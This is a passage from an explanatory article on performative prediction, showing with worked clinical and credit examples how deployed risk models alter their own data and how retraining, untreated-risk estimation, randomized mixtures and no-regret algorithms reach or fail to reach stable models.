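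Suppose that half of the patients have slow-growing tumors, half have fast-growing ones, and all have so far received radiotherapy. With radiotherapy, 70 percent of patients with slow-growing tumors and 40 percent of those with fast-growing tumors survive for some fixed period. Without it, only 60 and 20 percent would survive. A developer fits a model to the existing records, and doctors begin to treat only patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 50 percent. Patients with fast-growing tumors lose the treatment, and their survival falls from 40 to 20 percent.

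The model now appears to have improved. Its ranking score, the chance that a random survivor had a better prediction than a random patient who died, rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the groups. In the deterioration example, a helpful alert sharply lowered the same score. A hospital that kept models whose scores rose and replaced those whose scores fell would therefore keep the harmful model and replace the helpful one.

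Retraining doesn't correct the harm either. The next model predicts 0.2 for fast-growing tumors, doctors still withhold treatment, and the prediction is now exactly right. Starting with a different forecast wouldn't help, because even with treatment, these patients' survival rate is below the cutoff.

If treated patients with fast-growing tumors survived at a rate of 0.55 instead, there would be two stable predictions, 0.55 with treatment and 0.2 without. Training on the original records would reliably lead to the better one only if the records included enough of these patients. With 100 of them, there is about a 13 percent chance that fewer than half survived. The first model would then predict less than 0.5, doctors would stop treating this group, and later retraining would not reveal that the original estimate was too low by chance.

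Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, the requirement that predicted risks match observed rates. Developers normally want a model to be calibrated both before and after deployment. But if a model predicts 40 percent survival for a group and is correct both times, acting on the prediction hasn't changed the group's average survival. A model that stays calibrated has therefore been useless as a guide to treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model's prediction of 0.2 is correct before and after its own deployment, so the model stays calibrated but does not undo the harm that the first model did.

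### Predicting risk without treatment

The usual remedy in medical statistics is to predict a different quantity. Let Y⁰ be the outcome that a patient would have without the treatment in question. The developer then estimates

E[Y⁰ | X = x],

the average untreated outcome among patients with features x. Deploying the model changes who gets treatment but not what would have happened without it. If the features also stay the same, the target never moves, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning. The developer doesn't need the sensitivity assumption, however sharp the cutoff is.

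Treatment can change the features. A statin lowers cholesterol, which is one of the inputs to QRISK3, so a treated patient has a lower predicted risk at the next checkup. The developer would have to use measurements from before the treatment or adjust later ones for its effect.

A harder problem is that nobody observes Y⁰ for patients who received the treatment. The simplest approach is to fit the model only to untreated patients, but doctors rarely choose those at random. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but half are frail, with an untreated risk of 0.8, and half are robust, with an untreated risk of 0.4. Doctors can see who is frail, and they treat 40 of the frail patients and 10 of the robust ones. Only 10 of the 50 untreated patients are frail, so the average risk in the untreated group is 0.48. If the cutoff for treatment is 0.5, a model fitted to that group would put all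 100 patients below it, even though their average untreated risk is 0.6.

If the records included frailty, the developer could correct the error by giving each untreated patient a weight equal to 1 divided by the chance of going untreated. Each untreated frail patient would then stand for 5 patients and each robust one for 1.25, and the weighted average would be 0.6, the right answer. This works only under two assumptions:

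- The records contain everything that influences both the treatment decision and the outcome.
- Patients of every kind have some chance of going untreated.

Data collected in routine care cannot prove the first assumption. A strictly applied cutoff violates the second, because every patient above it is treated, which leaves no untreated patients there to give extra weight to. So the more closely doctors follow the model, the less its developer can learn from the records about the patients the model sends for treatment. Doctors who sometimes ignore a score make this estimate easier, if they record their reasons.

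A developer can also estimate treated patients' untreated risk by adding back the effect of the treatment. If a trial has shown that a drug lowers the risk by a quarter, a treated patient with a risk of 9 percent would have had a risk of 12 percent without it, assuming the effect in the trial holds for these patients. Regression discontinuity can estimate the effect from the hospital's own data, but only for patients near the cutoff, and often imprecisely. With the main Stanford estimate, a treated patient whose risk is 25 percent would have an untreated risk of about 35 percent, but the interval for the effect is consistent with an untreated risk anywhere from 26 to 45 percent.

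Records from before deployment can serve as an untreated group. *Predicting preventable hospital readmissions with causal machine learning* uses Kaiser's data from before and after the Transitions Program to estimate how much the program would help each patient. The earlier records become less useful as other parts of hospital care change.

Estimating the benefit of treatment also addresses a weakness of predicting only untreated risk. In the radiotherapy example, a perfect model of untreated survival would predict 0.6 for slow-growing tumors and 0.2 for fast-growing ones. Doctors who reserve treatment for patients with a good prognosis would still withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors, although it raises survival by 20 percentage points for them and by only 10 for patients with slow-growing tumors. Doctors need predictions of survival both with and without treatment,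 which doubles the number of unobserved quantities.

A randomly chosen hold-out set, as Liley and colleagues discuss, avoids the need to assume that the records are complete. Its cost depends on its size. Suppose that each held-out patient has on average 0.1 more complications, and that errors in a model fitted to n such patients cause 5/n more complications for every other patient. In a population of N patients the total is

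0.1n + 5(N − n)/n,

which is lowest when n = √(50N). A hospital with 10,000 patients would hold out about 700 of them, or 7 percent. A national system with a million would hold out about 7,100, or 0.7 percent. Under these assumptions, hospitals that pool their data can therefore expose a much smaller share of patients to the risk of going without treatment.

Random assignment is easiest to defend where doctors don't know whether the treatment helps. In 2022 Kaiser randomized 9,959 patients with a low predicted risk of readmission, whom its regular rule would have left out, to the Transitions Program or usual care. The readmission rates were 7.7 and 8.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital could randomize treatment only within a few points of its cutoff, which would show how patients there fare without it. The model would still have no data on untreated patients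 at the highest risk, and doctors would find it hardest to justify withholding treatment from them.

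## Guarantees that do not need the assumption

People rarely see a model's parameters. They respond to its predictions, or to decisions based on them, so one way to weaken the sensitivity assumption is to compare the change in the data with the change in predictions rather than in parameters. A more radical approach, which works for any distribution map, is for the developer to choose at random among several models instead of looking for a single stable one.

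### Smoothness measured by predictions

In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel require that any two models f and f' satisfy

χ²(D(f'), D(f)) ≤ κ × the average of (f(x) − f'(x))²,

where the average covers the population as it was before anyone deployed a model. The left-hand side is the *chi-squared divergence*. For each possible record, it takes the change in probability between the two distributions, squares it and divides by the probability under f. It then adds up the results.

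With this condition, the loss must be strongly convex in the prediction but need not be in the parameters. Squared loss meets this requirement even for a neural network, where it is usually not convex in the parameters. Retraining then converges if √(Cκ)M/γ is below 1, where M is the steepest slope of the loss as the prediction changes, γ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction, and C limits how much rarer any kind of person can become after deployment. The possible predictions of a neural network don't form a convex set, so for networks this factor doubles, and retraining is guaranteed only to get close to a stable model.

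The condition fails at a cutoff. In the earlier population, each percentage point of predicted risk near the cutoff contains 2 percent of patients, whose risk is 0.6 without treatment and 0.3 with it. Raising every prediction by 0.01 brings 2 percent of patients into treatment. Each of them contributes 0.3²/(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.375, so the divergence is 0.02 × 0.375 = 0.0075. The squared change in predictions is 0.0001, so κ must be at least 75. If predictions rise by only 0.001, the divergence is 0.00075 and the squared change is 0.000001, so κ must be at least 750. No finite κ works for every change, because the share of patients who switch, and therefore the divergence, shrinks in proportion to the change in predictions, while the right-hand side of the condition shrinks in proportion to the square of that change.

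The same population can satisfy the original assumption, so at a cutoff the newer condition is the stricter one.

Keeping the Wasserstein-1 distance and replacing only the distance between parameters would avoid this problem, but Mofakhami and colleagues show that their theorem then fails. In their counterexample, each model predicts (s/ε)x for some s between 1 and 3. Deploying it puts every record at x = εs, and the loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75. The next model s' must therefore satisfy s' × s = 3.75, so retraining can alternate between 1.5 and 2.5 forever, however small ε is. When ε is small, the records barely move, but the predictions are so steep in x that they still change a lot.

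The theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues covers feedback that changes gradually with the model's predictions. In their example of rejected applicants who copy other people's features, the bank rejects each applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where the predicted risk f(x) is between 0 and 1 − δ. For neural networks, the theorem guarantees convergence only if δ is above about 0.67. The bank would then reject every applicant with a probability of at least two-thirds, whatever the model predicted, so the model would have little influence. In simulations with a small network and real credit data, retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theorem predicts. Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that people often respond to decisions rather than predictions, but leave that case to future work.

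### Gradual treatment rules

An institution can make the response smooth by replacing its cutoff with a gradual rule. For the group of identical patients whose risk is 0.6 untreated and 0.3 treated, retraining converges if the probability of treatment rises linearly over a range of predicted risks wider than 0.3. Such a rule also satisfies the chi-squared condition for some finite κ, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the change in predictions.

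The theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues guarantees convergence only if the width of the range, w, is above about 0.46. The theorem requires √κM to be below 1. With predictions between 0.3 and 0.6, M is 0.7 and κ can be as large as (0.3/w)²/0.21, so √κM can be as large as about 0.46/w.

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a reason a decision-maker might want such a rule anyway. Near the cutoff, the two actions are about equally good, so choosing between them at random does little harm and lets the decision-maker learn what each one does. This is a good argument for randomizing within a few percentage points of the cutoff, but a range of 0.3 is far wider. If it were centered on 0.5, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.6 would have a one-in-six chance of going untreated.

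A stable model exists for any positive width. For ranges centered on 0.5, it changes as follows:

| Width of the range | Stable prediction | Share of patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.471 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.480 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 0.497 | 34% |

As the width shrinks to zero, the stable prediction approaches 0.5 and the share of patients treated approaches one-third. With a sharp cutoff, no single prediction can produce that share, because doctors treat either everyone or no one.

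### Retraining on older data

Standard retraining uses only the data from the latest deployment. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, studied what a developer gains by keeping older data. They first refined the condition of Mofakhami and colleagues by averaging the change in predictions over the data that the deployed model produces. This removes C, so retraining converges if √κM/γ is below 1. They also proved that no better general guarantee exists for retraining on the latest data alone. If the developer fits each model to the average of the last two data sets, retraining can converge for values of this ratio up to about 1.155, at least when C is close to 1.

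Their condition still contains the squared change in predictions, so the theorem doesn't cover cutoffs. But older data help there too. The identical patients again have a cutoff of 0.5, and the first prediction is 0.6:

| Data used for each refit | Successive predictions |
|---|---|
| Latest round | 0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, … |
| Last two rounds | 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.45, 0.45, 0.6, … |
| All rounds so far | 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.5, 0.45, 0.48, 0.5, 0.471, 0.488, 0.5, … |

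When the developer uses all the data, every third prediction from the fourth round on is exactly 0.5 and leads doctors to treat everyone. The predictions in between approach 0.5 from below and lead doctors to treat no one. The predictions therefore converge to 0.5, but the decisions keep switching, and doctors treat patients in one-third of the rounds.

If a stable model exists, using all the data can also help a developer find it. In the varied population whose untreated risks ran from 0.575 to 0.625, retraining on only the latest data alternated between average predictions of 0.3 and 0.6. Retraining on all the data, with the same fixed slope, gives successive averages of 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.5, 0.4875, 0.495, 0.4925 and 0.4929. Later refits stay at 0.4929, which is the stable value.

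### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo's work on online algorithms turns this settling into a general guarantee. They let the developer use a *mixture*, a probability distribution μ over models. The developer draws a model from μ, and people respond to that model's prediction. The mixture is stable to within α if, for every single model θ',

E[ℓ(z; θ) − ℓ(z; θ')] ≤ α, with θ drawn from μ and z drawn from D(θ).

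No single model would have had an average loss more than α below the mixture's over all the data the mixture produced. A stable model is the special case in which μ always picks the same θ.

Suppose the identical patients receive a prediction of 0.499 with probability 2/3 and 0.5 with probability 1/3. Doctors leave those with the lower prediction untreated, with a risk of 0.6, and treat the others, whose risk falls to 0.3. The average risk is 0.5, so the best single prediction in hindsight is 0.5. The squared distance between prediction and actual risk averages 0.02 for that single prediction and about 0.02013 for the mixture. The stability gap is the difference between these averages, about 0.00013, compared with about 0.01 for the best single model.

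This works because the rival must give every patient the same prediction. A developer who looked only at the patients given a prediction of 0.499 would find that 60 percent of them had complications. The mixture's predictions are right on average, but each one is wrong for the patients who receive it.

By the same measure, using older data reduces the gap. Mixing equally over the rounds of the cycle between 0.6 and 0.3 gives a gap of 0.0675. The repeating pattern that comes from using the last two rounds gives 0.025. With all the data, the gap falls to 0.0065 after 30 rounds and 0.0008 after 300.

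### Why no-regret algorithms are stable

The general theorem comes from *online learning*, which studies a repeated game. In each round t, a learner chooses a model θ_t, and then an opponent who has seen it chooses a loss function ℓ_t. After T rounds, the learner's *regret* is

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ_t(θ),

the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A *no-regret algorithm* keeps the regret growing more slowly than T, whatever the opponent does, so the regret per round shrinks to zero.

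Farina and Perdomo treat the population as the opponent in an online learning problem. After the developer deploys θ_t, a record z_t is drawn from D(θ_t), and the loss in that round is ℓ(z_t; θ). They prove that if the developer runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm and then chooses uniformly at random from θ_1, …, θ_T, the expected stability gap is at most Regret(T)/T. This bound holds for every distribution map, including discontinuous ones.

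The proof takes any rival θ' and writes the mixture's disadvantage as an average over the rounds of

E[ℓ(z; θ_t) − ℓ(z; θ')], with z drawn from D(θ_t).

It splits this average into two terms:

- The first term is the difference between the expected disadvantage and the disadvantage on the records that actually arrived. Given the past, each z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t), so this difference is zero on average. Lucky and unlucky draws cancel out.
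- The second term is the average disadvantage on the actual records. By the definition of regret, it is at most Regret(T)/T.

The classical proof compares the data under two models, so it needs a limit on how different those data can be. The proof here evaluates each rival model only on data that the deployed models have already produced, so it doesn't depend on what would have happened under the rival. The regret bound also holds when the data jump at a cutoff, because it allows for an opponent who sees the model and responds in the worst possible way.

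This bound holds in expectation, meaning that it averages over the random records before comparing the mixture with a rival. A rival chosen to suit one particular run may do somewhat better, so Farina and Perdomo also prove a bound that holds with high probability for a single run, with an extra term that shrinks roughly like 1/√T.

Known regret bounds then give the rates. Let S be the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, B the greatest distance between two allowed models, and d the number of parameters.

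| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on the expected gap after T deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Retraining on all past data, or gradient descent | S²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
| Convex | Gradient descent | 1.5SB/√T |
| Squared or logistic, without a penalty | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | Proportional to d(log T)/T |

For a single forecast between 0 and 1 under squared loss, S and γ are both 2, so the first bound is (1 + log T)/T. It falls below 0.01 after about 765 deployments. The bound for losses that are merely convex would require 90,000.

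The example in which every outcome flips at 1/2 shows how the mixture forms. Under the original rule, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Starting from 0 and refitting to all past outcomes gives forecasts of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. From the third round, the odd-numbered forecasts are exactly 1/2, and the even-numbered ones are 1/2 − 1/(2(t − 1)). The average squared error exceeds that of the best fixed forecast by 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000.

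If a forecast of exactly 1/2 produces an outcome of 1 instead, as in Farina and Perdomo's version, the even-numbered forecasts approach 1/2 from above (2/3, 3/5, 4/7). (The formula in their paper keeps every forecast at or below 1/2, which would make every outcome 1 under their rule.) Under either rule, the forecasts concentrate around 1/2, which is also the performatively optimal forecast here.

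The proof also applies to several institutions whose models affect one another's data. The earlier convergence result of Narang and colleagues required the square root of the summed squares of the institutions' feedback strengths to be below 1. Four banks with a feedback strength of 0.6 each would not meet this condition, since √(4 × 0.36) = 1.2. The new theorem only requires each bank to run a no-regret algorithm on its own data, and the resulting mixture is over combinations of the banks' models.

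Farina and Perdomo also cover populations with memory, in which the data depend on every model deployed so far. Redeploying an old model might not bring back its old data, so the guarantee applies to the sequence of models rather than to a mixture. It is that no single model would have done much better than the sequence over the same history. But the algorithms still need the outcome of one deployment before choosing the next model, and waiting for that outcome would have taken years in Wisconsin.

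### Random forecasts and calibration

The idea of randomizing forecasts to guard against adversarial outcomes is older than performative prediction. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather, meaning that it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. Foster and Hart explain that no deterministic method can guarantee this, because it might rain exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50 percent, which is the example that flips at 1/2 with rain as the outcome.

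Very little randomness may be enough. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes a method by Kakade and Foster in which the forecaster calculates a definite forecast and then randomly rounds it to a nearby value. The mixture of 0.499 and 0.5 similarly randomizes between two nearby values.

But Foster and Vohra assumed that the weather can't depend on the forecaster's random draw. If the outcome can depend on the draw, the calibration error may never shrink, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. Patients' outcomes can depend on the draw, because doctors see the drawn prediction and act on it. For the identical patients, no forecast matches the risk it produces, so strict calibration is impossible even with randomization.

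Stable mixtures avoid this because stability is a weaker requirement. Foster and Hart study a weaker form of calibration that pools nearby forecasts, treating 0.499 and 0.5 as nearly the same. A forecaster can achieve it without randomizing, even if everyone sees the forecast before acting. In their method, each new error tends to offset past ones. They call it "backcasting" because it does not really predict tomorrow's weather.

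Perdomo had already used similar ideas in 2025 to find stable predictors under outcome performativity, with *multicalibration* in place of ordinary calibration. Multicalibration requires the average of c(x, p)(y − p) to be close to zero for every function c in a chosen collection, where p is the prediction and y is the outcome. For example, if c is 1 for patients over 65 and 0 for everyone else, the prediction errors must nearly cancel out among those patients.

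One suitable algorithm gives more weight to past errors from cases that resemble the current one, then searches for a prediction at which the weighted errors cancel. After n rounds, the developer keeps all n prediction rules and picks one at random for each new person. The error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, however abruptly the outcome responds to the prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a suitable choice of functions makes the result stable to within twice that error.

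This result covers fewer situations than the later theorem because it requires the features to stay fixed. But the predictor doesn't have to come from the same class as the predictors it is compared with, so the comparison can include neural networks without the developer having to train a stable one.

### How many deployments are necessary

The no-regret theorem can require many deployments. A platform that deploys 36 models a year would need more than 21 years to complete 765 deployments. In their September paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to about d log(1/α), ignoring constants and smaller factors. Their result also holds for any distribution map.

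Their algorithm repeatedly shrinks the region of models it searches. Each time, it deploys a model near the center of the region, collects a batch of records and estimates the average gradient of the loss. The gradient shows which direction from the deployed model lowers the loss on those data, so the algorithm discards the part of the region on the other side of that model. When the region is small enough, the algorithm stops deploying models and uses the stored gradients to calculate each deployed model's weight in the mixture.

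With one parameter, the procedure repeatedly halves the range of candidate forecasts. For the identical patients, it starts with all forecasts between 0 and 1 and deploys 0.5. Doctors treat everyone and the risk is 0.3, so the forecast is too high and the procedure discards everything above 0.5. It next deploys 0.25. Doctors treat no one and the risk is 0.6, so the forecast is too low and the procedure discards everything below 0.25. The following forecasts are 0.375, 0.4375 and so on.

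After eight deployments, the tested forecasts include 0.5, which is 0.2 too high, and 0.496, which is about 0.1 too low. Giving the first about one-third of the weight and the second about two-thirds makes the errors cancel. The resulting stability gap is about 0.0005, smaller than the gap after 300 rounds of retraining on all past data.

Each deployment now needs a large batch of records instead of a single record. The batch size grows as 1/α² for convex losses and 1/α for strongly convex ones. This suits a platform with plenty of data and few chances to deploy.

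Farina and Perdomo also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when α is below about 1/d. They construct distribution maps in which deploying a model reveals only the value and slope of an unknown function at one point. An algorithm that finds a stable mixture would then also find the function's approximate minimum, and earlier work had shown how many points any such search must examine.

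For a model with d = 11 parameters and a target gap of α = 0.01, d log(1/α) is about 51. The platform would need about a year and a half if the constants are small. A neural network with a million parameters would require millions of deployments. Gradient descent may be better for large models with convex losses, since its bound doesn't contain d. For a tree ensemble whose questions stay fixed, d would be the number of final groups.

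### When one model is enough

If the feedback is smooth and ρ is at most 1, the developer can replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters of the models in it. Farina and Perdomo prove that this single model is stable to within the same α.

This requires a slightly stronger kind of stability, which their algorithm provides. For every rival θ', the average of

∇ℓ(z; θ) · (θ − θ'), with θ drawn from μ and z drawn from D(θ),

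must be at most α, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss in the parameters. For a convex loss, this quantity is at least as large as the mixture's disadvantage against θ', so a mixture that meets the condition is also stable in the ordinary sense.

The result is useful when ρ is just under 1, where the standard guarantee for retraining gives only very slow convergence. The result's bound on the number of deployments doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, and it still holds at exactly 1. A developer who wants a model close to the stable model itself, not just close in loss, needs a smaller α. The squared distance is at most 2α/(γ(1 − ρ)³), so at ρ = 0.99 the distance can be large unless α is tiny. Making α a million times smaller adds only about 14d deployments, but each one needs far more records.

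When decisions depend on a cutoff, averaging the models can remove the stability. The predictions in the patients' mixture average just under 0.5. If the hospital deployed this average, doctors would treat no one, the risk would be 0.6, and the gap would return to about 0.01.

### Limits of stability as a goal

These guarantees need a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give an example in which deploying θ, a number between 0 and 1, puts all the data at z = θ, and the loss of a model θ' is 1 − (z − θ')². The loss is highest when a model is exactly at the data, as every deployed model is. For any mixture of deployed models, either θ' = 0 or θ' = 1 would have had an average loss at least 1/4 lower on the resulting data. Few developers would choose this loss, but the loss of a neural network also isn't convex in its parameters, so the general guarantee doesn't extend to networks.

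Even with a convex loss, exact stability may be impossible. If a share q of the identical patients receives treatment, the gap is at least (0.1 − 0.3q)², which is zero only at q = 1/3. But untreated patients must have a prediction below 0.5, which keeps the gap slightly above zero. A developer can bring the gap as close to zero as desired, which is enough for most purposes.

Stability also does not imply low performative risk. In Perdomo's example where every forecast is wrong by 0.01, an equal mixture of 0.5 and a slightly higher forecast is almost exactly stable, but its performative risk is close to the worst possible.

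For the identical patients, the near-stable mixture does have almost the lowest possible performative risk, 0.25. It is still bad for them:

| Policy | Complications per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 300 |
| Cycle from retraining on the latest data | 450 on average |
| Near-stable mixture | 500 |
| Treat no one | 600 |

Stabilizing the predictions therefore causes 50 more complications per 1,000 patients than leaving the cycle alone. When no single stable model exists, a nearly stable mixture must bring the average risk close to the cutoff, which it does by limiting how many patients receive treatment. If a better drug lowered the risk of treated patients from 0.3 to 0.1, the treated share would fall from one-third to one-fifth, and the average risk would still be 0.5.

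Changing the loss doesn't solve this. Suppose the hospital uses a loss that counts complications. Any other model would have the same loss on the existing records, so every model has a stability gap of zero, including one that leads doctors to treat no one. To compare policies, the hospital has to consider what would happen under models it hasn't deployed, and stability doesn't measure this.

The mixture also treats identical patients differently. Two people with the same records and the same risk may receive predictions of 0.499 and 0.5, and only the second gets the treatment. This random assignment is hard to defend when doctors know that the treatment halves the risk.

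If they don't know the treatment's effect, they can learn it from the lottery, which works like a clinical trial. A developer who pools all the records and looks for the best single prediction loses this information. A hospital that compared the two groups would see a risk of 0.6 without treatment and 0.3 with it. If the treatment were safe and affordable, the hospital would start treating everyone and abandon the stable mixture.
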